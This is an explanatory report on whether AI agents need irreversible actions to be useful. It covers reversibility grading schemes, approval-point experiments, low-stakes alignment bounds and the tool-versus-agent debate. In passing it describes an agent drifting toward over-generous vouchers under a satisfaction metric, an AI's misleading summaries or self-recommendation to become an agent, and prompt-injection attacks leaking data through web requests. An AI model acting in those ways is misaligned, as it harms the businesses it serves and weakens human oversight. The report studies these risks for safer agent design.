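# Does a useful AI agent have to take consequential and irreversible actions?

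## What is being asked, and why does it matter whether an agent's mistakes can be undone?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run parts of their operations, and all of these jobs include some steps that nobody can undo. An agent without access to those steps is much easier to make safe, because people can repair whatever it gets wrong. But the restriction also makes the agent less useful, and the forbidden steps may be the ones that make it worth having. The question is how much usefulness an agent loses without such steps, and whether it can still be useful at all.

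This report's definition of an agent follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models. Anthropic measured what agents do by counting tool calls. A tool call is one use of one tool by an agent.

Suppose a small company sells kitchenware online and has an agent handle its customer email. The agent has one tool for looking up orders, one for saving a reply in the drafts folder and one for sending it. A customer asks whether she can still return a pan. The agent looks up her order, which is one tool call, and composes an answer. The company can now arrange things in two ways. It can have the agent save the answer as a draft, which an employee reads and then sends. Or it can allow direct execution, in which the agent sends the answer itself and no person approves it first. The word "draft" will cover any output that changes nothing until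 a person adopts it, so advice, plans and code that nobody has yet merged into a product are drafts too. The employee's check before the message goes out is a review. (An agent that only ever drafts comes close to what the safety literature calls tool AI, a system that advises and leaves the acting to people.)

An agent may write the same reply whether it sends it or saves it as a draft, but a mistake can do more harm once the reply is sent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. He booked a flight, but the airline's employees later told him that it didn't allow retroactive applications, and the dispute over the refund went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). If the chatbot's reply had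 been saved as a draft, an employee who knew the policy could have deleted it.

### Consequential and irreversible are different things

Three terms describe what people can do about an action after the fact. An action is reversible if someone with the authority to do so can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but somebody can offset its effects at a known, bounded cost, as a shop does with a refund. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or offset the effects at an acceptable cost. Finer scales exist, such as the five-level one in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), but these three terms cover many cases.

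A sent email cannot be undone, but the harm it causes can sometimes be compensated. Anthropic, which counted 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, gives emailing a customer as its example of such an action. Waghmare and Sufi likewise put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least recoverable class, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because a backup cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent promises a customer a discount that does not exist, the company can compensate for the error by honouring the promise and losing a few dollars. But if the agent reveals one customer's medical reason for a return to another customer, no payment can make that information private again.

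An action is consequential if getting it wrong would matter a lot to someone, whether or not anyone can undo it. An action can therefore be consequential, irreversible, both or neither, and the kitchenware company could encounter all four cases in a week.

| | Someone can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | The agent files a newsletter under "complaints", and an employee moves it back. | The agent buys a two-dollar postage label that the seller will not refund. |
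| **Serious harm if wrong** | The agent archives a lawyer's letter that needs an answer within 30 days, and an employee finds it in the first week. | The agent sends the names and addresses of all customers to a stranger. |

The two-dollar label is irreversible, but no sensible company would hire a person to guard against that mistake. Whether the mistake with the lawyer's letter can be undone depends on when someone catches it. Moving the letter back to the inbox repairs everything in the first week, but on day 31 it restores only the mailbox, because the deadline has passed.

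Business writing often treats being consequential and being irreversible as the same property. In the letter to Amazon's shareholders that Retail Week printed in full in 2016, Jeff Bezos contrasted decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", which he called one-way doors, with changeable ones, which he called two-way doors and wanted small groups to make quickly. That gives only two names to the four possible combinations of the properties. A later Amazon shareholder letter goes further and defines a two-way door as a decision one can walk back with "few (if any) ramifications", which makes being reversible and being harmless a single condition. This leaves no proper place for the archived lawyer's letter or the postage label, because each has only one of the two properties.

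Separating consequence from reversibility matters when deciding how to supervise an agent, because each property calls for a different response. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that estimates both for every tool call. The paper compares two actions with the same 20% chance of error, a read-only search that is easy to repeat and an irreversible transfer. The controller multiplies the chance of failure by the consequence to get the expected loss, which determines how much checking the action deserves. Reversibility determines which kinds of checking are available. The agent can first try a reversible change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but it can't rehearse a transfer of money this way, so the transfer may need a person's approval.

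In their simulation, 7.02% of task runs contained a seriously harmful error when the controller matched the safeguard to the action in this way, compared with 15.53% when automatic verification was the only safeguard. These figures are weak evidence because much of the gap follows from the simulation's assumptions that verification leaves 42% of failures in place, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%.

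### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), explained in 2021 why safety is easier when errors can be repaired. He calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its operators keep collecting data and retraining it, which changes its behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens.

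This removes what is normally one of the hardest parts of the problem. In a low-stakes setting, the developer doesn't have to foresee the unfamiliar situations in which an agent that behaved well in training might behave badly. When the kitchenware company launches a new product and the emails change, the agent may answer poorly for a day or two, but the bad answers go into the training data and little harm is done.

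The formal version is a bound on how much worse the system does, in total, than a fully aligned one would have done. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate it: if the system trains on a perfect objective, the shortfall is at most O(ρk√T). The O means "up to some constant factor". The other symbols are these:

- ρ (rho) is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total value achieved.
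- k is the latency, the number of decisions the system takes before retraining catches up with a given one.
- T is the total number of decisions.

Whether a mistake can be undone affects ρ. To value a decision, Christiano imagines that the system behaves well at every step after it. An error therefore adds little to ρ if later good behaviour can correct it, even if it looked alarming at the time, while an error that can't be corrected counts in full, including all the later harm it causes.

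Suppose the company's agent sends 1,000 replies a day, the worst possible reply loses 20 dollars, and the operators retrain every night. Then ρ is 20 dollars, k is 1,000, and ρk is 20,000 dollars, which is the most the agent can lose before the next retraining. Christiano's bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If the company could bear a 20,000-dollar loss, the setting is low-stakes, even though nobody can unsend the emails.

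The bound gives a long-run guarantee because the permitted shortfall grows with √T while the number of replies grows with T. The average permitted shortfall per reply, ρk/√T, therefore keeps falling, and a hundred times as many replies cuts it to a tenth. But the guarantee is loose. With the hidden constant set to one, it improves on the trivial limit of a 20-dollar loss per reply only after a million replies, which takes this company 1,000 days. How fast the operators correct the agent matters as much as how large its errors are. Retraining every hour, for example, would reduce k to about 42, and the bound would become informative within two days.

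Suppose the agent also answers wholesalers, and one careless acceptance could bind the company to a contract that loses it 5 million dollars. Such emails may be rare, but ρ is a maximum, so one possible case is enough to raise it to 5 million dollars for the whole deployment, and ρk to 5 billion. After a million replies, the formula allows a shortfall of 5 trillion dollars. The theorem is still true, but it no longer rules out any outcome the company fears. Nightly retraining does not help, because the agent learns from the bad contract only after the company is bound by it.

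Most machine learning theory has the same weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal is for the average shortfall per decision to approach zero, and that a system can meet this goal while making arbitrarily severe mistakes. A loss of 5 million dollars averages 50 cents a reply over ten million replies. But the company goes bankrupt on the day of the loss, so there are no later replies to average over.

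Plaut and colleagues therefore use a different measure. They multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the chance of avoiding it altogether. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster on each reply has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 replies without one. Plaut and colleagues then prove that, in general, a learning system must either keep asking a human mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. They get a better result under further assumptions, chiefly that the mentor's way of deciding is learnable and that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. An agent that hands some of its decisions to the mentor can then shrink both the total added risk of catastrophe and its rate of questions towards zero.

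We can call the boundary between deployments whose errors people can repair in time and those in which one error can do lasting, serious harm the recoverability line. The company with 20-dollar errors is on one side of it, and the company with the 5-million-dollar contract is on the other. The line follows the lower right cell of the table. It can move without any change to the agent. If the wholesale contract let the company withdraw within a week, and an employee reliably read every new contract within that week, the loss from one bad reply would be small again.

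### What small errors can still add up to

Christiano thinks AI systems could do enormous damage even in a low-stakes world. He imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, the situation could deteriorate piece by piece without anyone recognising any one piece as harmful. He describes a similar default picture of failure on Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast, comparing humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and cannot work out whom to hold accountable.

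The bound does not rule this out, because it assumes a perfect training objective. Suppose the kitchenware company trains its agent on customer satisfaction scores, and the agent becomes slightly more generous with vouchers every week. No reply loses more than 20 dollars. The scores rise, so each night's retraining strengthens the habit it ought to correct. Buhl and colleagues allow for such failures with a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong after training. If that share is 1%, the company can lose up to 200 dollars a day, and this daily loss does not shrink over time as the loss from the first term does. The proof also covers only well-behaved (convex) problems, which exclude neural networks, though Christiano expects a similar result for them on heuristic grounds.

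### The two positions

One position holds that an agent limited to actions that can be undone cannot do the valuable work in business, research or operations, because that work ends in commitments such as a payment, a signed offer or a change to a system that customers depend on. If a person has to make every commitment, the company still has to pay for that person's time and wait until they are available.

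The opposing position is that most of the value lies in drafts, proposals and changes that people can reverse, and that a person can keep the few remaining steps with little loss. Bezos's letter gives this some support, since he thought most decisions were "two-way doors", meaning they could be reversed. Buhl and colleagues also lend some support by arguing that some highly consequential deployments could still be low-stakes. Their example is an agent in an offline data centre that does one to two weeks' worth of human research in 12 hours and sends out a paper, after which its environment is reset.

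## How finely can the reversibility of an action be graded, and does the grading hold up?

Both positions assume that someone can sort an agent's actions into reversible and irreversible ones. This is difficult because two calls to the same tool may differ in whether people can undo them. Researchers have therefore proposed grades of reversibility instead of a yes or no, and in 2026 two groups tested whether these grades improve decisions about what an agent may do.

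### Why yes or no is not enough

The strictest definition comes from research on automated planning. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines reversibility relative to a set of starting states. An action a is reversible over that set if one fixed sequence of actions, the reverse plan π, undoes a for every state s in the set where a is possible, so that π(a(s)) = s.

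The choice of starting states matters. Suppose the kitchenware company's agent tags a customer as a wholesaler, and the reverse plan is to remove the tag. This works for every customer who did not already have the tag. If a customer did have it, adding it again changes nothing, but removing it afterwards deletes a tag that belongs there. The same call is therefore reversible for some customers and not for others, unless somebody recorded who had the tag beforehand.

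A yes-or-no answer also ignores the amount of damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent penalised for making its starting state unreachable gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They demonstrate the problem in a small simulated world where an agent has to push a box out of its way. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, the box stays there for good. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back later, but it then ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. This harmless move therefore gets the maximum penalty too, so the agent has no reason to avoid the corner.

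Their remedy is to measure how many other states an action puts out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(c, x), 0)

Here c is the current state and b is the state to compare it with. R(b, x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from b to x, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. A state with the box in the corner now scores worse, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. But the formula needs a list of all possible states, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a company.

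Reversibility also depends on how much time is allowed. *Learning to Undo* (2025) grades each action by the estimated probability that the system will return to its earlier state within K steps, using a running average of past outcomes. The grade's weakness is that it measures how often the system does return, while people want to know whether it could. If the company's agent files emails in the wrong folder and nobody moves them back, the filing gets the same low grade as a deletion.

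### Grading actions by what it takes to undo them

Most schemes for agents that use business software sort actions into a few classes. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) add a fourth class to the familiar reversible, compensable and irreversible. The fourth, idempotent, covers actions that do not change the world, such as reading a file. In their scheme, creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it, and booking a ticket is compensable because the traveller can cancel it for a fee. Settling a payment and deleting unique data without a backup are irreversible.

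The formal condition for the reversible class is exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, which means that carrying out the action a and then its inverse a⁻¹ has the same result as doing nothing. The formal condition for the idempotent class is less successful because it requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file. Only the verbal definition, that the world stays unchanged, makes the class safe.

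How hard a step is to undo depends on its class. If a user changes her mind halfway through a task, the idempotent steps take no effort to undo, and the reversible ones take as much as the inverse action does, which is usually little. A compensable step that conflicts with her new request always involves some loss, and a conflicting irreversible step makes it impossible to give her everything she now wants. Zhai and colleagues stress that a better model cannot reduce this effort or loss once the agent has acted, because both depend on the tools.

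They also propose scoring a whole task by the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. From this they derive a minimum number of costly steps. If the share is 0.75, at least a quarter of the agent's actions should carry an unavoidable cost. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent with three lookup tools and one payment tool has a share of 0.75, but it may well make 200 lookups for every payment.

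Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) try to grade reversibility more finely in *POLAR*, with a score between 0 and 1. For each tool, a human expert records which other tool undoes it and how confident the expert is in that entry. An exact inverse gets a score equal to that confidence. An inverse that works only under some condition gets the same score while the condition holds and zero afterwards. A compensating action loses a fraction for what it leaves unrepaired, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% give 0.81. Irreversible actions score zero, a plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks anything below 0.80. The 979 plans that the program approved had only four different scores (1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810), so in practice the scale amounted to a handful of classes.

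Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, including one that the other schemes lack, for damage that people can repair only with someone else's help or with open-ended effort.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing outside the agent has changed. | Act alone. |
| **R1, restorable** | The agent can write the recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change. | Act, then notify someone. |
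| **R2, compensable** | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost. | Ask, or stay within an approved budget. |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort. Changes to access, passwords or availability also belong here. | Ask every time. |
| **R4, irreversible** | Nobody can recall or compensate the effect, as with a disclosure or the destruction of the only copy. | Never act alone. |

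R1 has three strict conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet only the first condition. If a log shows that the agent raised a price from 30 to 35 dollars, the company can see which price to restore, but the log doesn't give anyone permission to restore it, and customers may already have seen the higher price.

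An action's class can also change over time. A flight booking with free cancellation for 24 hours is practically reversible on the first day, compensable for a fee after that, and irreversible once the plane has left. Waghmare and Sufi's records therefore include a field for the length of the undo window, and anyone who claims R1 because of a saved copy must state how long the copy will exist.

### Five actions, classified

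Suppose an agent corrects a delivery date in a private file. The edit is R1, the second-mildest class, if the company's software saved a copy beforehand, the agent is allowed to write to the file, and no outsider reads it. Without the copy, the old text is lost and the same edit is R4, the worst class.

**A refund.** The agent refunds 40 dollars to the wrong customer. The ledger records the earlier state, but the agent cannot take the money back, so R1 is out. The company can ask her to return it, which depends on her cooperation and makes the refund R3. If the company has decided in advance to write off any stray refund under 50 dollars, the cost is bounded and R2 is defensible. Zhai and colleagues would call the payment irreversible once it has settled. (A refund usually compensates for a mistake. Here it is the mistake.)

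Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong return deadline. Waghmare and Sufi's rule classes the email as R4, as it does any intended delivery to an outsider. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can counterbalance. A correction does repair most of the harm from a wrong deadline, but the same tool can also send private information. If the class has to cover everything the tool can send, R4 is the safer choice.

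Suppose the agent deletes a shop's live database of orders. With no backup, this is R4. If the last backup was at midnight and the deletion happens at three in the afternoon, the earlier state isn't fully recorded, because 15 hours of orders are missing. Even with a perfect backup that the agent is allowed to restore by itself, the deletion is R3 rather than R1, because the shop was offline in the meantime. Changes to availability are R3, and the most severe effect decides the class.

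Suppose an agent publicly announces a sale that does not exist. The agent still has the text and can delete the post within a second, so the post meets the conditions about records and authority. But it is R4 because people may have read it. A post scheduled for tomorrow is still R1, since the agent can remove it before anyone sees it.

### Do the labels hold up?

Waghmare and Sufi, who work at a small lab in Singapore, applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers. A server here is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, which included every tool labelled R1 or R2, and rated 148 of them.

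| Draft label | Tools in the registry | Rated in the review | Rating matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 |

More than four fifths of the tools are at one end of the scale or the other. They either change nothing or belong to the most severe class, and the finer distinctions concern the remaining 88. (These are tools on offer. How often agents call the severe ones is another matter.)

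Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels. Most of the matches were at the two ends of the scale, where 58 of 68 ratings agreed, compared with 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable in R1 and moved the other 30 to more severe classes. The sample over-represents the middle classes, so the overall match rate understates agreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its size would raise the rate to roughly 74%.

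Some of the disagreement arises because the definitions leave questions open. If changing a calendar entry sends an automatic notice to the guests, Waghmare and Sufi's convention is to grade only the change, while a cautious reviewer may count the notice as a disclosure. Reviewers can also disagree about who is available to carry out the recovery. The review can't settle which labels are right, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. The 738 checks that their classification program passed can't settle this either, because the expected answers came from the program's own rules.

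Existing tool labels are cruder. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can answer four yes-or-no questions: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol (2026)). A tool with no answers counts as potentially destructive. The answers are only hints, because a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

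Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes and compared the results with the draft labels for the 481 tools that had usable hints. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter, and for 61 of those the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. The hints can't express compensation, so the translation necessarily misplaced all 13 tools labelled R2. For the other differences, it's unclear whether the hint or the draft label is wrong.

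### Finer grades did not mean fewer interruptions

One reason to grade actions finely is to let an agent make harmless changes without asking and stop only for the others. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old, from two public benchmarks. They used a program to count the approval points, where the agent would have had to stop and ask. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their grading produced 1,904 approval points, compared with 1,895 under a plain rule that lets the agent read freely but stops it at every change.

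The result is less surprising given that the program responds to the five classes in only two ways. It lets R0 and R1 calls through, subject to any existing permissions, and stops the agent at R2, R3 and R4. Compared with the plain rule, the scheme can therefore avoid interruptions only for R1 changes, and few changes are R1. A pre-approved budget for R2 actions might have avoided more, but the test did not include one.

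The program also has a safeguard that adds interruptions. Once the agent has read data, any call that could carry data to an unapproved destination counts as R4. This includes fetching a web page, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the count fell to 1,891 interruptions, four fewer than under the plain rule.

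The safeguard did improve security. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could trace it to a particular call. The program would have stopped the agent at all 29 calls, and the plain rule at 18. The program catches the other 11 only because it treats web visits as possible leaks. A third rule, which stops the agent only at high-severity actions, needed just 1,087 approval points in the harmless runs but would have stopped the agent at only 9 of the 29 calls. Nobody approved or refused anything in this test, so it does not show how people would have answered the requests or how the agent would have continued.

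The experiments of Kang and colleagues also give little support to fine grading. On simulated airline tasks, their full scoring scheme raised a small model's average task score by 0.080. A version that kept only the tier for exact inverses raised it by 0.087. None of the airline tools has an exact inverse on record, so this version blocked nearly every change, and the benefit may have come from blocking changes in general. On retail tasks, the full scheme often did harm. It repeatedly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request, and one larger model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

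### Restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later work

Even a correct R1 label can mislead if other people keep working after the agent acts. Suppose the kitchenware company's agent enters a wrong price in a shared document at nine o'clock. At ten a colleague adds a paragraph about holiday shipping. At eleven someone notices the price and restores the copy saved just before nine, which corrects the price but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

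The formal condition for an inverse doesn't cover this case because it describes an action that is undone immediately, and here the colleague's edit comes in between. Restoring the old copy undoes both edits, but the company wants the state that the colleague's edit alone would have produced.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same flaw in penalties that compare the world with its starting state. In one of their simulations, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the penalty leads the agent to take the dish off the belt. They propose comparing the world after each step with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. By this standard, undoing the agent's mistake should leave the colleague's paragraph in place.

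Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, each on four versions of the file:

- **Restoring the whole saved copy** worked when nobody had edited the file since. When somebody had, it erased the later work every time.
- **Restoring only an unchanged file** never erased anything, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever there was a later edit.
- **Merging the versions** removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the program left the decision to a person.

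The outcome can be worse in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. The documented way to undo an agent's commit, or saved version, is to go back one commit. If a contributor has added a commit in the meantime, this removes the contributor's commit from the history and leaves the agent's mistake in place, although the contributor's file survives on disk. In a database, deleting a table that the agent created also deletes any rows that other people have added since. The database then matches its state before the agent acted, so a test that compares only those two states would report a perfect recovery.

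Recovery can also depend on software that the agent does not control. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a richer editor. The tests are narrow. The researchers picked the cases, so the results can't establish how often recovery fails in real offices, and the later edits always came one at a time, so they can't establish what happens when two people write at once. But they do show that the name of a tool does not settle whether its effects are reversible.

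Undoing an action can erase work done after it, a problem older than AI agents. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo function for an email server because restoring a backup loses the mail that has arrived since. Their system, an early example of software that carries out the undoing itself, returns to the old state, lets the operator fix the fault, and then repeats everything the users did in the meantime. This saves the later work, but it cannot change what people have already seen. If the operator repairs a faulty spam filter this way, a message may vanish from the inbox of someone who has already read it.

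## Why would an agent that only advises be worth less than one that acts?

An agent that only writes drafts leaves nothing to undo, but people have to do the remaining steps themselves, and the agent may learn less than it would by acting. Researchers have argued since 2012 about how much less useful this makes the agent.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), proposed that developers build advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. Karnofsky then co-directed GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the user can follow it or not. Karnofsky described the two kinds of system as programs with two steps each:

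- **A tool AI** calculates which action would best achieve a given aim, based on the data it has. It then reports that action to the user, along with its likely effects and some good alternatives.
- **An agent** makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

A tool AI is just as good as an agent at finding the best action, because the first step is identical. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so they could choose the second freely. He expected a tool AI to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe", and to be the default form of advanced AI. He also saw no reason to expect a program that only displays its scores to deceive the user, since it has no aim that deception would serve.

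His tool AI could still collect some data by itself through a fixed set of safe actions, such as Google queries, and it would ask people for any other data it needed. People could drop some of their checks once they had seen that a step worked. Such a tool is already close to an agent that acts alone wherever its mistakes do no harm.

Two early critics argued that an AI's advice is only useful if the user can judge it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), noted that if the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, if an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), argued that a realistic plan would consist of many small steps, such as funding a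 certain laboratory or typing certain commands. The user would have to rely on the AI's summary of where those steps lead, so a bad summary could be as dangerous as an agent.

This objection is strongest for plans that nobody can check. A driver can look at a suggested route, and an employee who knows the return policy can check a drafted reply about returns. For such work, Karnofsky's proposal still offers protection, and the objections that matter are about what is lost when an agent only advises.

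### People want the result

The best-known case against tool AI is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016 and revised since. It begins with the economic argument that people want results more than information. People who ask for directions want to be at their destination, preferably without driving. Investors want money rather than excellent advice about which stock to buy. An army wants to kill its target rather than learn where he was an hour ago. Someone with thousands of photos wants to find a particular one, whatever the software scores on a standard image test.

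This is true, but how much it matters depends on how much work the advice leaves. A driver with perfect directions still has to do all the driving, while an employee with a good draft only has to read it and press "send". Advising instead of acting therefore loses less value in office work than in driving. A later section covers measurements of the value of drafts.

Wanting a result also doesn't always mean wanting an irreversible action. Finding a photo changes nothing. A self-driving car can usually drive back, although nobody can undo an accident on the way. Only the other two examples, the stock trade and the killing, have desired results that nobody can undo.

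Yudkowsky had made a related point about ordinary software, most of which acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver. In his view, programmers usually leave people out because getting their advice takes too much time and effort or adds too little. Mistakes in these two examples do little harm, since the computer can reallocate memory again a moment later and a poor fuel mix wastes only a little petrol. But he also mentions systems that stabilise a skidding car and programs that trade stocks within microseconds. Their errors can do lasting harm, and people let them act anyway because a human would be too slow.

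Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a very intelligent tool AI is its owner's most capable resource. For many goals, the best plan the AI could report would therefore be to turn it into an agent with that goal.

Advice can also have nearly the same effects as action if people follow it automatically. Gwern points out that many drivers follow Google Maps and similar apps, which changes the traffic they are meant to predict. Each driver may get the route that looks fastest while traffic across the whole area slows down. If users follow a tool AI's advice without thinking about it, the tool has lost much of its safety advantage, and the users still have to carry out the advice themselves.

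### People slow the work down

Gwern also argues that a person who has to approve each decision soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If the person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. But a person has to approve an action beforehand only if nobody can undo it afterwards. The kitchenware company's agent can file 1,000 emails in a minute, and an employee can check the folders in the afternoon. Requiring prior approval for reversible actions like these would slow the agent unnecessarily.

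People can also make the result worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and humans came to contribute mainly by preparing openings.

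This shows that a human check can lose its value as the AI improves. But although chess players can't take back a move, a lost game does little harm, and teams can play thousands of games to find out whether the human helps. A company can't find out in the same way whether its reviewer prevents a disaster that would happen once in a million replies. After years of good results, it might remove a reviewer it still needs.

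### Is an agent never worse than a tool AI?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent always performs at least as well as a tool AI. An agent can do everything a tool AI can, because it can choose to only communicate, and it performs better when acting helps.

Reversible actions can be added to the argument as a middle case. Let T be the set of things a draft-only system can do, R the same set plus all reversible actions, and A the set of all actions. Each set contains the one before it, so the best available option can only improve:

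max V over T ≤ max V over R ≤ max V over A

Here V is the true value of an option. The agent does not know V, so it picks the option it estimates to be best, and every added option is another it can overestimate. Gwern acknowledges part of this problem by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from the exploration.

The kitchenware company's agent also answers wholesalers, and having an employee review a reply costs the company 50 cents. One reply in a million would bind the company to the contract that loses it 5 million dollars, which is an expected loss of 5 dollars per reply. If the employee would have caught every such reply, an agent that sends its replies directly saves 50 cents but loses 5 dollars, making it worse than the draft-only version by 4.50 dollars per reply. It becomes better only if it recognises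 more than 90% of the dangerous replies and leaves those for the employee.

The agent can't safely learn this from experience, because each lesson costs 5 million dollars. That is why the learning systems Plaut and colleagues studied rely on a mentor.

The step from T to R is much safer. If the agent files an email wrongly, the company loses the time it takes to notice and move it, and the agent can learn from the correction. As long as people catch errors while they can still undo them, Gwern's conclusion is roughly right for reversible actions. That doesn't show that access to irreversible actions also makes an agent more valuable.

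An agent that chooses not to act also differs from a tool AI that is unable to. If the company never connects the agent to the tool for sending email, it knows the agent won't send any. If the company connects the tool and relies on the agent's restraint, it has to trust the agent in every situation, including ones that nobody tested.

### Does acting make an AI system more intelligent?

Gwern considers another argument more important than the economic ones. If acting improves a system's learning and reasoning, a tool AI will give worse advice than an agent would, in addition to leaving more work to people. In that case, Karnofsky would be wrong to claim that tools and agents calculate the best action equally well.

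The argument depends on some information being much more useful than the rest. Suppose the company's agent has to learn above what weight the packers use a double box. If it sees the packers' decisions for randomly chosen parcels, it needs on the order of 100 examples to get its error rate down to 1%. If it can choose which parcels to ask about, it can halve the remaining range of weights each time by asking about the middle, so about seven questions are enough. Gwern cites the general result that, for a simple problem of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

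Asking a packer a question is an action in Gwern's sense, but it does no damage, and neither do most of the actions in the essay. The table uses Gwern's categories and adds a last column showing the lasting effects of a bad choice.

| What the system chooses | Examples | What a bad choice leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| **How to compute an answer** | Which parts of the input to focus on, and how long to compute | A worse answer, but no change outside the system |
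| **How to train** | Which examples to study next, and how much to adjust after each | A worse model, which the developers can replace with a saved copy |
| **Which data to request** | A label for the case it is least sure about | Some wasted time for the person who answers |
| **How to design the model** | The number and type of its layers | A design that the developers discard |
| **What to do in an environment** | Moves in a game, movements of a robot arm, adaptive experiments | Anything from a lost practice game to lasting physical damage |

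The first category defines "action" very broadly. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Language models that only answer questions also use attention. If that counts as acting, then every modern chatbot is partly an agent, and the evidence is of little help in deciding whether a company should let a chatbot send email.

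Only the last category involves an environment, and even there the action is often harmless. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves from recorded games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level because it could explore positions that no human game contained. This is strong evidence that a system can learn more by acting than by studying a fixed set of data. But AlphaGo played all those games against itself inside a computer, and could start a new one whenever it lost.

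Gwern raises one difficulty that reversible practice may not solve. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of what happens after one. A system trained only on such records may fail badly outside routine situations. A simulation can supply the missing experience, but only if its designers know what the disaster would look like. If they do not, some knowledge may come only from real attempts that nobody can repeat safely. A person can still decide whether to make such an attempt and give the results to the AI, as Karnofsky's rule for data collection allows.

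### Tools and agents can be parts of one system

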